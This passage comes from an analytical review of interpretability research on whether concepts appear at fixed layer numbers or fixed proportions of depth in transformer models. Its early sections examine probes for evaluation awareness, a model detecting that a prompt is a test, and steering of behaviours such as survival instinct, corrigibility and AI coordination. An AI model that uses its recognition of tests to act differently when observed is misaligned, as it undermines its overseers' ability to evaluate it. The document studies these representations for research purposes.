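Llama 3.2 is the exception to the shift from late to early layers. Its peaks were at layer 6 of 16 and layer 12 of 28, which gives a depth exponent of about 1.2, close to the exponent of 1 for a fixed proportion of depth. But Manek tested only two sizes, both small. The Qwen models didn't peak in their first layers until 14 billion parameters, so larger Llama 3.2 models might also peak there.

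### Why a peak at layer 1 may not be a concept

Manek suggests that larger models might represent a test more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, which would make it readable in earlier layers. That is hard to reconcile with a peak at layer 1, because Manek reads the stream before each layer runs. At layer 1, each token's vector is only its embedding. The model has not yet combined any words, so the vector can't represent a property of the whole prompt.

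The probe direction at this layer may have nothing to do with tests. If all 203 pairs look like the typical one above, the vector at the answer token is always the embedding of either "A" or "B". Averaging over the pairs then gives some multiple of the difference between these two embeddings, whatever the questions are about. (The difference would cancel if A and B were the "yes" answer equally often, but that is impossible with an odd number of pairs.) A prompt's score is then the average of how "A-like" its tokens are.

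That score depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often. In Qwen2.5-14B it separates test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.754, so the two sets of prompts must use different words. The peak in Qwen2.5-32B comes after only one layer, so word differences could plausibly explain it too. They don't explain why smaller Qwen models peak late, because the early layers of those models also have access to the words. The largest models may also have a later peak that is almost as high, in which case a small change in the scores could move the best layer across the whole network.

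Nguyen and colleagues compared a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with simple cues, using what appear to be the same pairs and 400 test prompts as Manek. Their probe at layer 23 of 80 reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It therefore detects something beyond length and formatting, though not necessarily beyond vocabulary. Manek's result for Gemma-2-27B, an AUROC of 0.586, is no better than prompt length, so its peak at layer 14 of 46 is weak evidence of where the model recognises a test.

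In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of probe in 15 models and found that different families represent evaluation awareness at similar relative depths, mostly in the early to middle layers. But they left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because those models behaved differently, often peaking in late layers. Excluding them makes the model families look more alike.

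They left Qwen out because its models might have been trained on evaluation data. Manek checked this for the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, the Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the other families did, and they predicted these prompts less well than similar ones. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, although the training data may still have included more general text about AI evaluations.

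Gemma-3-27B was also an exception. Chaudhary and colleagues found a peak at layer 3 in this model and kept it in the analysis. They found the Qwen2.5-32B peak at layer 2, as Manek did, so the early peak is at least reproducible with this method.

### The same model can have several best layers

The best layer for a concept also depends on the examples used to train the probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes for evaluation awareness on Llama-3.3-70B in six ways. They used five sets of examples, either made for the purpose or adapted from other datasets, and used one set twice with different labels.

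Four of the six worked best at layer 23 or 24 of 80, but the weakest worked best at layer 71. The model and the 400 test prompts were the same each time.

The layer where a probe works best can also depend on how researchers test it. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict how hard a problem is. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe worked best around layer 30 when the training and test problems were in the same language, and around layer 14 when they were in different languages. Every model in the study had the same two peaks in probe performance, but their layer numbers shifted with the model's depth. This is evidence against a fixed layer number for either peak, though a peak doesn't show where the model first represents difficulty.

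### Steering seven behaviours in four models

Raj tested steering in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours were:

- sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views)
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown)
- survival instinct
- myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later)
- AI coordination (cooperating with other AI systems)

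For each behaviour, Raj computed a difference of means at every layer, added and subtracted it at that layer, and measured how much the model's choice between two answers changed. Raj then tried more strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. Because the first search covered every layer, it could have revealed a fixed layer index, unlike the search for answer correctness.

The results agree closely across the three models with 32 layers, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The best layer for refusal, hallucination and AI coordination was 13 in all three, and the best layers for the other behaviours were between 11 and 16. Because these models have the same number of layers, their agreement supports both hypotheses equally.

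Of the four models, only Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers, can distinguish a fixed index from a fixed proportion, and it fits neither. Its best layer for refusal was 18, whereas a fixed index predicts layer 13 and a fixed proportion predicts a layer between 11 and 12. The shallower model therefore has the later best layer, which gives a depth exponent of about −2.3. The fixed index is closer, but still off by five layers.

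The best layer for steering also varies less between the seven behaviours than between the models. It was layer 13 for six of the behaviours in Mistral and five in Llama 2, and layer 18 for five in Qwen2.5. It seems more likely that each model has a range of layers where steering works well, whatever the behaviour, than that the best layer measures how much processing a concept needs. If it did measure that, refusing a request and preferring a short-term reward would need almost exactly the same amount of processing, and both would need several more layers in Qwen. Raj measured every behaviour as a choice between two answers, and this shared format may contribute to the similarity between behaviours.

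### Steering with three candidate layers

Azizi and colleagues steered three of the same models but tested only three layers for each task. They split each steering vector into directions in which a small change has large, erratic effects on the output and directions in which it has small, steady ones. The best layer is the one where the steady part least often pushed the model's behaviour the wrong way.

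For sycophancy, the best layer was 14 in both Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. This is weak evidence for a fixed index. The candidates in both models were layers 10, 14 and 16, so the two would have agreed one time in three by chance. Layer 14 also wasn't a good layer for Qwen, since steering there went the wrong way on half of the inputs. Mistral couldn't have matched at layer 14, because its candidates were layers 19, 20 and 21.

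Refusal is a fairer test of the fixed-index hypothesis because Qwen and Llama again had the same candidate layers (10, 16 and 20). The best layer was 20 in Qwen and 10 in Llama.

Sentiment provided a similar test of the proportional-depth hypothesis. The candidate layers were at exactly a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of both models, but the best layer was at three quarters in Qwen and at half in Llama. With so few candidates, these mismatches are only weak evidence against either hypothesis.

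We can also compare the two steering studies directly, as they share three models and two behaviours:

| Behaviour | Model | Best layer, Raj | Best layer, Azizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 20 |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 10 |
| Refusal | Mistral-7B | 13 | 8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Mistral-7B | 13 | 19 |

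The two studies differ by two to six layers for the same behaviour in the same model. Some of this comes from the choice of candidate layers. For refusal in Mistral, for example, Azizi and colleagues tested only layers 8, 10 and 12, so they couldn't have found layer 13. They also used different prompts and a different measure of success. Both studies place refusal later in Qwen than in Llama or Mistral, which suggests that this difference is real. But a gap of five layers between two models is weak evidence that the models differ if researchers used a different method for each.

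### Patching the language of a text

Mazaheri tested where a model carries information that the prompt never states. Each prompt contains a short table that matches languages with symbols, such as "Japanese" with K, followed by a passage in one of those languages. The model has to give the symbol for the passage's language, so it must recognise the language and then look up its symbol.

Mazaheri copied the residual stream at the last few tokens of one prompt into a second prompt with a different passage and a different table of symbols for languages. If the first passage is in Swedish and the copied activations carry the language, the model should answer with the symbol for Swedish in the second prompt's table. If they carry only the finished answer, it should give the symbol from the first prompt's table. The test can therefore distinguish the concept from the output it leads to.

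In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, patching had no clear effect up to layer 33. At layers 36 to 42, the model increasingly answered with the symbol for the copied language. The effect continued at later layers, but the model could no longer do the task reliably, so Mazaheri doesn't treat those results as evidence that the language was transferred. In gemma-4-31B, which Mazaheri lists with 62 layers, layer 37 was the only one where patching had an effect and the model could still do the task.

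Mazaheri concludes that the effect occurs at the same fraction of depth in both models, about 0.60, but it also occurs at the same layer number. If the effect occurs at a fixed layer number, the range in gemma should be 36 to 42, as in Qwen. If it occurs at a fixed fraction of depth, the range should be about 35 to 41. Layer 37 is in both ranges, so comparing these two models can't distinguish the hypotheses. Mazaheri compares fractions because layer numbers are "not comparable across checkpoints", but this is an assumption that the comparison doesn't test.

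The agreement is still interesting because the models are built differently. In Qwen3.6-27B, only every fourth layer has standard attention, and the rest carry information between tokens with another mechanism. Gemma-4-31B is a more conventional transformer from another company. If the match isn't a coincidence, it suggests the concept's location doesn't depend on the details of attention.

The model may represent the language well before layer 36, at the tokens of the passage itself, and only later move it to the end of the prompt. When Mazaheri patched layer 33, the copied language disappeared in later layers. About half of the effect survived after patching at layer 36, and nearly all of it did from layer 39. One explanation is that later layers can still read the original passage and restore its language.

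A much shallower model would separate the hypotheses, and Mazaheri tried Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. If the proportion is fixed, the effect should appear at about layers 18 to 21, while a fixed index of 36 is impossible in this model. Patching gave no interpretable result, because the model solved only 61% of the prompts even without it. Guessing among the four symbols would give 25%, however, so Llama-3.1-8B can evidently recognise the language and use it to find the symbol at least some of the time. The task therefore can't require 36 layers in every transformer.

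## Does depth track abstraction?

Even if researchers found sarcasm at layer 12 in every transformer, "layer 12" would name a level of abstraction only if more abstract concepts appeared at later layers and each layer held content at a single level. There is fairly good evidence that concepts appear in roughly the same order across models, although that order may not run from less to more abstract. The evidence mostly suggests that a layer can hold content at more than one level.

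### From grammar to meaning

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The paper found that BERT's layers handle language tasks in much the same order as traditional language software, which labelled parts of speech, parsed the grammar, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to the people or things they refer to.

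The order, with part of speech before pronoun reference, fits a rise in abstraction, but it could also simply reflect how far apart the relevant words are. We can often guess a word's part of speech from the word alone, whereas working out who "she" is may require information from much earlier in the text.

Jin and colleagues extended the idea from grammar to facts, emotions and reasoning under the name "Concept Depth". For each of nine sets of yes-or-no questions, they trained a probe at every layer of nine models, which have 18 to 40 layers.

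To test whether more complex concepts come later, they needed a ranking of complexity that didn't come from the probes. They obtained one by putting the same questions directly to three other language models and averaging their accuracy. But they took the final labels, "easy" and "complex", from the probe curves:

| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Accuracy when asked directly | Final label |
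|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | Whether a coin is still heads up after people flip it or leave it | 59.2% | Complex |
| CommonClaim | Whether a common-knowledge claim is true | 64.9% | Easy |
| Sarcasm | Whether a headline is sarcastic | 66.0% | Easy |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 69.7% | Complex |
| Counterfact | Whether a factual statement is true | 71.3% | Complex |
| HateEval | Whether a tweet is hate speech | 76.4% | Easy |
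| STSA | Whether a film review is positive | 91.2% | Easy |
| Cities | Whether a city is in a given country | 92.0% | Easy |
| IMDb | Whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | Easy |

Jin and colleagues label a dataset easy if the probes do well in early or middle layers, and complex if they succeed only in deeper layers or not at all. Complex concepts therefore appear deeper partly by definition. Questioning the three models directly gives a different ranking. CommonClaim and Sarcasm, which are labeled easy, were harder for the models than StrategyQA and Counterfact.

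They do report a significant correlation between the models' accuracy and the probe results, but this could reflect how accurate the probes become rather than the layer where they become accurate. Probe accuracy on the two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and Coinflip, also tended to peak in the middle layers and then decline, so even the "complex" tasks were not easiest to probe near the final layer.

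Difficulty is a poor measure of abstraction. One statement in Cities places Lodz in the Dominican Republic, and one in Counterfact places Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. The second is more obscure but no more abstract, since both are claims about where a place is.

They also found that larger models in a family mostly reached their plateau at a smaller relative depth. This would happen in deeper models if concepts appeared at a fixed layer, but it would also happen if better models recognised concepts in earlier layers. Several of the models also have the same number of layers. Qwen-4B and Qwen-14B, for example, have 40 each, so depth can't explain a difference between them.

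### Fifty-eight properties of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, avoid circular labels by taking their data from people and collections of text, not from the models they probe. They used 58 properties of English words. Some are ratings, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly people experience what it names through smell. Others measure behaviour, such as how quickly people recognise the word. Another 16 come from collections of text and describe how often the word occurs or how varied its contexts are.

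Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten models for these properties. Five are encoders like BERT, which read the whole text at once, each with 24 layers. The other five are decoders like GPT, which predict the next word, with 24 to 64 layers. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the value of each property from the word's vector. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled values, so that fitting noise would not raise the result. They located each property by its centre of mass, which is the average relative depth of the layers, with each layer weighted by how far its score rose above the lowest score across layers.

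Word frequency and similar properties appeared in earlier layers, while emotional, sensory and social properties appeared in later ones. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 properties by depth in each model and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When they averaged each word's vector over 50 natural sentences, the correlation was above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type.

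This is good evidence for the shared-order hypothesis. The decoders differ widely in depth but resemble each other more than they resemble the encoders, so models don't need the same number of layers to share an order. The result doesn't show whether a property has a fixed layer index or a fixed relative depth, because dividing a model's layer numbers by its total number of layers doesn't change the ranking.

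The 58 properties aren't independent tests, since ten of them are word frequencies from different collections of text. The correlations remained without the measures of frequency and of how varied a word's contexts are, but familiarity and the age at which people learn a word are also closely related to frequency.

It is also doubtful that this order tracks abstraction. How strongly people associate a word with a taste or a smell is among the most concrete aspects of its meaning, yet these sensory properties appear later than word frequency. The order runs from facts about the word itself to facts about what it means, which doesn't show whether a model represents abstract meanings later than concrete ones.

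The positions also depend on how researchers obtain the vectors. When Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models each word without a sentence, the properties tended to peak later and their order was less consistent across models. They found that changing this method could matter as much as changing the model.

### Concepts that form more than once

So far, each concept has had one position in each model. Henry questions that assumption with what he calls concept allocation zones, the stretches of depth over which a model separates texts with a concept from texts without it. He measures the separation at layer l as

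S(l) = ‖μ₁(l) − μ₀(l)‖ / √(½(v₁(l) + v₀(l)))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two groups of texts, and v₁ and v₀ are the total variances within them. S is high when the averages are far apart compared with the spread of each group. Henry plots S against depth and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks. Each piece is a zone, so every layer belongs to exactly one.

He applied this to seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, in 35 models. On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the order of events in time had peaks at layers 4 and 12. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, causation had peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23.

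A defender of the fixed-complexity hypothesis could reply that these are different concepts with the same name. Layer 4 might detect words such as "before" and "after", while layer 12 represents the sequence of events the text describes. Each concept could then have its own level of complexity and its own layer.

Henry has some evidence that the versions differ. In 34 cases with more than one peak, he measured the cosine between the concept directions at an early peak and a late one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The averages for different concepts ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. Random directions would give about 0.02, so the early and late versions are related but far from identical.

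He also tested whether the early version is about words and the late one about meaning. If so, the early direction should lie closer than the late one to the embeddings of relevant words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. Both directions were almost at right angles to those embeddings, with no detectable difference between them. This result doesn't refute the idea, because a model could detect a word without its concept direction pointing towards that word's embedding. But it leaves no direct support for the view that early peaks are less abstract than late ones.

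### How well do models agree on the order?

If a concept can have several peaks, its place in the order depends on which peak counts. Henry measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Here is an invented example with five concepts:

| Ranking | Earliest | | | | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
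| Average of all models | negation | sentiment | causation | certainty | credibility |
| One model | sentiment | negation | credibility | causation | certainty |

Five concepts make ten pairs. The model reverses three of them: negation and sentiment, causation and credibility, and certainty and credibility. The other seven agree, so τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

That is almost exactly the median of 0.404 in Henry's larger dataset, which covers 17 concepts in 28 models. The value was positive in 27 models and zero in the other, so the models very likely share some order. But with three pairs in ten reversed, the order is too loose to support a scale on which every concept has its own step.

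The agreement also depends on the rule for choosing a peak. In his own test with seven concepts and 29 models, Henry ranked the zones by a score that combines how far a peak stands out, how wide its zone is and how strongly the activations vary along a single direction. When he used the highest-scoring zone for each concept, the median τ was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance. When he used the tallest peak instead, with the same models and texts, the median was 0.43.

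In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Henry reported a median of 0.473 for the seven concepts, with a positive value in every model. In the second version, from August, he writes that he could not reproduce this figure and considers the prediction unsupported at that scale.

A concept's measured depth also depends on the example texts. A language model wrote the examples for the seven concepts. When Henry tested four models with examples from 14 different language models instead, broad categories of concepts kept their order, but the peaks of individual concepts moved by a median of about 9% of the network's depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model.

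In the second version, Henry also withdraws a claim that would have been more direct evidence for shared levels. In the first version, he counted his prediction that early versions of a concept match across models as confirmed, with a positive result in all 563 trials. He now leaves the prediction open because those trials lacked proper controls.

### Directions that turn with depth

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the companion paper, Henry follows a concept's direction through each zone. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine of only 0.285, so depth changes more than how strongly the model expresses the concept.

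Some of that difference could be measurement error. To check, Henry split the texts for each concept in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97 in most of the models he checked. He compared them at the peak, where the signal is strongest, so the error is probably larger at the start of a zone, but it would have to be far larger to account for a drop to 0.285.

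Even within one model, the direction that separates credible from dubious text at layer 12 may poorly predict the direction that does so at layer 20. This makes it harder to say what "the same concept at layer 12" would mean.

The companion paper also ranks concepts by the depth at which their direction settles, defined as the first layer after the concept's main zone. For 12 of the 17 concepts, the median was in the last tenth of the network. These late values don't by themselves show that most concepts need nearly all of a model's layers, because the method guarantees some of them. A concept's last zone always ends at the final layer, whatever the curve looks like, and there is no later layer for the direction to settle in. For this reason, 493 of the study's 1,091 zones (45%) end there.

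Ranking the concepts by settling depth places some of them differently than ranking them by peak. Exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) is the deepest of the 17 concepts by peak but only the sixth deepest by settling depth. Certainty is in the middle by peak but second deepest by settling depth. Neither measure is wrong, but a claim that certainty is more abstract than exfiltration would depend on which one we chose.

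Some positions also look odd if depth measures abstraction. On average, the order of events in time settles later than sarcasm. Most people would probably call sarcasm more abstract, since recognising it means seeing that a writer doesn't mean the words literally.

### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

The claim that each layer holds one level of abstraction is easiest to test with concepts that have a clear order. Bogdan used three kinds of text. For a text about one item, such as "An apple", the probe predicts whether the object is edible. For a text about two items, such as "A church and organ", it predicts whether the two are related. For an analogy between two pairs, such as a seed and a tree with an egg and a chicken, it predicts whether the analogy is valid.

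In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the results look like a hierarchy. Properties of single items were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7, relations at layers 8 to 12, and analogies at layers 10 to 15. The difference between relations and analogies is small but in the expected direction.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies by contrast both had one peak at layers 12 to 16 and another at layers 25 to 33. The two peaks appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies that Bogdan ran on this model, and were clearest in the separate outputs of attention and the MLP.

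We can compare these peaks with the layers that a fixed index and a fixed proportion would predict from the smaller model:

| Concept | Peak in the 28-layer model | Fixed index, 80 layers | Fixed proportion, 80 layers | Observed, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two items | 8–12 | 8–12 | 23–34 | 12–16 and 25–33 |
| Analogy between two pairs | 10–15 | 10–15 | 29–43 | 12–16 and 25–33 |

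For both concepts, the earlier peak is close to where a fixed index predicts, and the later peak overlaps with the range a fixed proportion predicts. A researcher who recorded only one peak could find support for either hypothesis, depending on which peak it was. If we use the midpoint of each range, the depth exponent for relations is about 0.3 for the earlier peak and about 1 for the later one.

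Bogdan tested only one 80-layer model, which is too little to establish that a deep model processes the relation once at a fixed layer and again at a fixed proportion of its depth. It is also a chat model, so its later training might contribute to the pattern. He suggests two explanations, both of which he regards as speculation. The model may run two hierarchies, one for the nearby text and one for the wider context, or it may process the relation again after gathering information from the rest of the text.

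Whatever the explanation, if the ability to read relations marks a level of abstraction, this model reaches that level twice.

### Old information in late layers

In the 28-layer model, properties such as "is edible" became harder to read after layer 7 but slightly easier again in the last few layers. Bogdan suggests that the model becomes less abstract at the end because it has to predict a particular next word. If so, the most abstract content would be somewhere in the middle, and a layer before that point could be as abstract as a layer after it. Tikhomirova and Wulff's results fit this in one respect, since none of the 58 properties was easiest to read at the final layer of any model.

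In another experiment, Bogdan added about a hundred words of unrelated text after the items and read the activations at the last word. The probes could still detect whether the two items were related, but they worked best at later layers than without the added text, around layer 35 in the 80-layer model.

The relation between a church and an organ is equally abstract whether or not a hundred words follow it, so the change in depth must come from something else, perhaps the work of carrying information across the text. Pronouns in BERT raise the same problem. Here the concept stayed the same and only the distance changed, which makes this some of the best evidence that depth can change without a change in abstraction.

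Neighbouring layers can also differ sharply in what they add. Between about layers 40 and 70 of the larger model, attention outputs alternated from layer to layer between carrying a lot of information about the items and carrying little. The same layers tended to be high or low in different experiments, which would be unlikely if the alternation were only noise. If each layer made the representation one step more abstract, we would expect the layers' contributions to change more smoothly.

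Tikhomirova and Wulff found a flatter pattern in the residual stream as a whole. When they gave the models words in context, the probes kept 80% to 90% of their best score across large parts of the network. Linear probes can therefore read a word's frequency, its emotional tone and how people experience the thing it names from the same middle layer. We would expect this of a stream that keeps most of what earlier layers add to it. The layer where one kind of content is easiest to find may therefore hold other kinds too.

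### Measuring abstraction without using depth

If "abstract" just means "found in later layers", no experiment could show that later layers are more abstract. Researchers need to rank concepts by abstractness before they look inside the model.

One way to measure abstraction is by human judgement. Henry proposed ranking concepts by ratings of how concrete they are, or by their position in WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words from general to specific, but he ended up using his own ranking. He found that more abstract concepts tend to have wider zones, with a modest correlation of about 0.31 over 17 concepts in 45 models. This result concerns the width of a zone rather than its depth. Ratings from other people would make the test more independent, but they would still measure what people find abstract, which may have little to do with how a transformer builds a concept.

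Bogdan's materials suggest a definition closer to the fixed-complexity hypothesis. One concept is more abstract than another if it is a relation between instances of the other. In one of his harder analogies, "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", both halves contain related items, so we can only find the fault by comparing the two relations. An analogy is therefore one level above a relation, whatever layer either appears at. But this definition can only rank concepts that build on each other, so it can't tell us whether sarcasm is more abstract than credibility.

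Abstraction could also be measured by how much the input can change before a representation stops working. Bogdan trained probes to tell whether an animal would eat a food, using only herbivores, and tested them on carnivores. A probe that had only learned to recognise plants would fail, because lions don't eat plants. The probes transferred best around layer 10 of the 28-layer model. Researchers could also vary the wording, topic or language, and treat a representation as more abstract if it keeps working across more of these changes.

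Abstraction doesn't always rise with depth, if we measure it by how well a representation works across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representation of problem difficulty that worked best across languages was in the middle of the network, and the one near the end was more tied to a particular language.

This kind of score measures how abstractly a layer represents one particular concept. At layer 12, for example, the representation of sentiment might be similar across languages while the representation of sarcasm still depends on particular phrases. The layer as a whole would have a level of abstraction only if most concepts scored about the same there.

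## What else could make the layer numbers agree?

If researchers find a concept at the same layer number in several models, the number may mark a shared level of abstraction, but the agreement could also come from the choice of models, the method or the example texts. Some of these alternatives produce similar numbers only in models of similar depth. Others are harder to rule out because they would produce the same number in a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one.

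### Similar depths

If the best layer for a concept tends to be near the middle of a model, that alone is enough to produce similar layer numbers in the many open models with 26 to 32 layers. Suppose the best layer in each model falls at random between 40% and 60% of depth. It would be one of layers 12 to 16 in a 28-layer model and 13 to 19 in a 32-layer model. The two models would agree to within two layers 54% of the time.

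The layer numbers could also agree because the concept appears near the middle of each model and the models have similar depths. The fixed-index hypothesis predicts the same agreement, so the agreement favours neither explanation. Adding a much deeper or shallower model can separate them, because its middle falls at a different layer number.

### Flat curves and unstable peaks

The peak layer means little if distant layers do almost as well. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes at ten depths in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 32 layers each, and in Gemma-3-12B, which has 48. One of their concepts is "unknown", meaning that none of a model's six answers to a question is correct. In LLaMA and Qwen, the AUROC for this concept stayed within 0.01 of its maximum at every tested layer from 3/8 of depth upwards:

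| Layer | 12 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.943 |

The peak is at layer 28 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen, but this ten-layer gap is not meaningful. LLaMA's result at layer 18 is only 0.002 below its best, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.008 either way. The curves for truthfulness and sentiment varied by up to about 0.03 over the same range of layers.

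A method can select different layers each time it is run. In *BLADE*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a method to pick the four layers that are most useful for predicting whether a model has reasoned long enough to answer correctly. They ran it ten times on the same data for each of two 36-layer Qwen3 models. The overlap between two runs, measured as the number of shared layers divided by the number chosen in either run, averaged 0.12 for the 8B model and 0.13 for the 4B model. Picking layers at random would give about 0.07. Yet the AUROC barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 or less. Fu and colleagues suggest that the information is spread redundantly over many layers.

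A flat curve leaves many good layers to choose from, but not all layers are good. In the same study, the best single layer of the 8B model gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and shorter reasoning than the worst one.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply, with good reason, that noise should scatter the layer numbers instead of aligning them. If the peak were equally likely to fall at any layer from 12 to 32, three models would all peak at the same layer about once in 440 attempts. This reply holds if researchers test every layer, the noise in each model is independent, and no shared rule breaks ties between layers.

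*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses the earliest layer with the highest score. This rule is sensible, but it can make the layer numbers agree when probes are perfect at almost every layer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 1 at every depth of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base on one set of texts. If the scores were exactly tied, the rule would give the first layer in both models, and also in an 80-layer model.

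To guard against this, researchers can report every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best one. They can also look at the onset, which flat curves affect less. With a threshold of 0.85, Sadeghi and Becker's results for "unknown" put the onset after layer 4 and no later than layer 8 in both 32-layer models. In Gemma, it comes after layer 6 and no later than layer 12. These ranges fit both a fixed index of 7 or 8 and a fixed proportion of depth. Testing the layers in between would narrow the ranges.

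### One layer for many inputs

Studies usually report one best layer for a concept, averaged over many prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) examined prompts separately as they steered Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B (40 layers) towards 13 behaviours. For each prompt, they varied the steering strength and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose. The best layer for a single prompt differed from the best layer overall by 3.8 layers on average in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

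An average over prompts can peak at a layer that suits few of them. For example, if half the prompts respond best at layer 10 and half at layer 18, and the effect falls off slowly on either side of each peak, the average effect may be highest at layer 14. When two models of similar depth both have a wide spread of best layers, averaging will tend to put both peaks near the middle.

Some of this spread is noise, because which of the 32 layers works best for one prompt depends partly on chance. Choosing the best layer for each prompt after seeing the results improved the effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. On new prompts, its choices raised the average effect by about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. These smaller gains are better evidence that the best layer depends on the input.

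Different prompts may need different amounts of processing, in which case the layer number depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the concept. Plotting the best layer for each prompt would help settle this. A narrow cluster around the same layer in every model would support the hypothesis far better than matching averages.

### Steering strength

Steering results also depend on the strength of the intervention. Because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, a steering vector of fixed length changes the stream's direction less at later layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Steering would then seem to work best at a middle layer, whatever the concept.

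This could even produce the same layer number in models of very different depth. Suppose the stream starts at length 10 and grows by 5 at each layer, and steering works best when the added vector is 10% as long as the stream. A vector of length 8 then works best where the stream has length 80, which is after layer 14. The total number of layers doesn't enter the calculation, so the best layer would be 14 in both a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model.

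Real streams don't grow so evenly. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stream in Gemma-2-2B has a typical length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A vector of fixed length would be only 40% as strong relative to the stream at layer 24. But Khan and colleagues say their settings applied about 2.5 times more force at that layer, where the steered text became incoherent. That would make sense if their software multiplied each setting by the stream's length, although their formula adds a fixed amount. Either way, the same setting is a different intervention at the two layers.

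They also looked for the smallest strength at which each of up to 100 features raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of the features needed more than the strongest setting at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. Researchers who test only a fixed range of strengths could mistake this difference for evidence that refusal is represented at layer 20 and not at layer 36.

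Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that settings of this kind can create a trend. When they used raw steering strengths and a fixed layer, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. But the same raw strength moved the stream by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. The trend disappeared when they corrected the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength.

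The usual fix is to set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length, but the same fraction doesn't always have the same effect in different models. Sadeghi and Becker did this and still used a reference strength of 0.1 in LLaMA and Qwen but 0.01 in Gemma. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the stream's length also varies much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in the other two families.

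Steering strength can't explain agreement between probes, because probing adds nothing to the residual stream. If a concept's onset, measured both by probing and by steering, fell at the same layer number in several models, a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss steering strength as the explanation.

### Coarse grids and layers chosen on the test data

Testing only some of the layers makes exact agreement more likely. If researchers test every fourth layer, a concept that peaks at layer 11 in one model and layer 13 in another may well appear to peak at layer 12 in both.

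Models can also appear to agree on a layer because it was the deepest one tested. Wu and colleagues report that every Qwen3 model in their main analysis steered best at about 0.8 of depth, but 0.8 was the deepest of the three depths they tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). A finer sweep in four models also found the strongest effects in late layers, which suggests that the preference for late layers is real, but the agreement on 0.8 mostly reflects the choice of depths. Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment have the same problem. Steering with the mean difference was strongest at layer 28 in both 32-layer models, and layer 28 was the last layer they tested.

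Layer numbers can also agree across studies because researchers reuse layers that worked before. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered in a band of middle layers because it had been reliable in earlier sweeps. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it means that another success at middle layers is not independent evidence for where a concept is.

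A full sweep solves the problem of grids, but choosing the best layer on the test data creates another, because the best of 32 noisy scores is usually too high. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the final one only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

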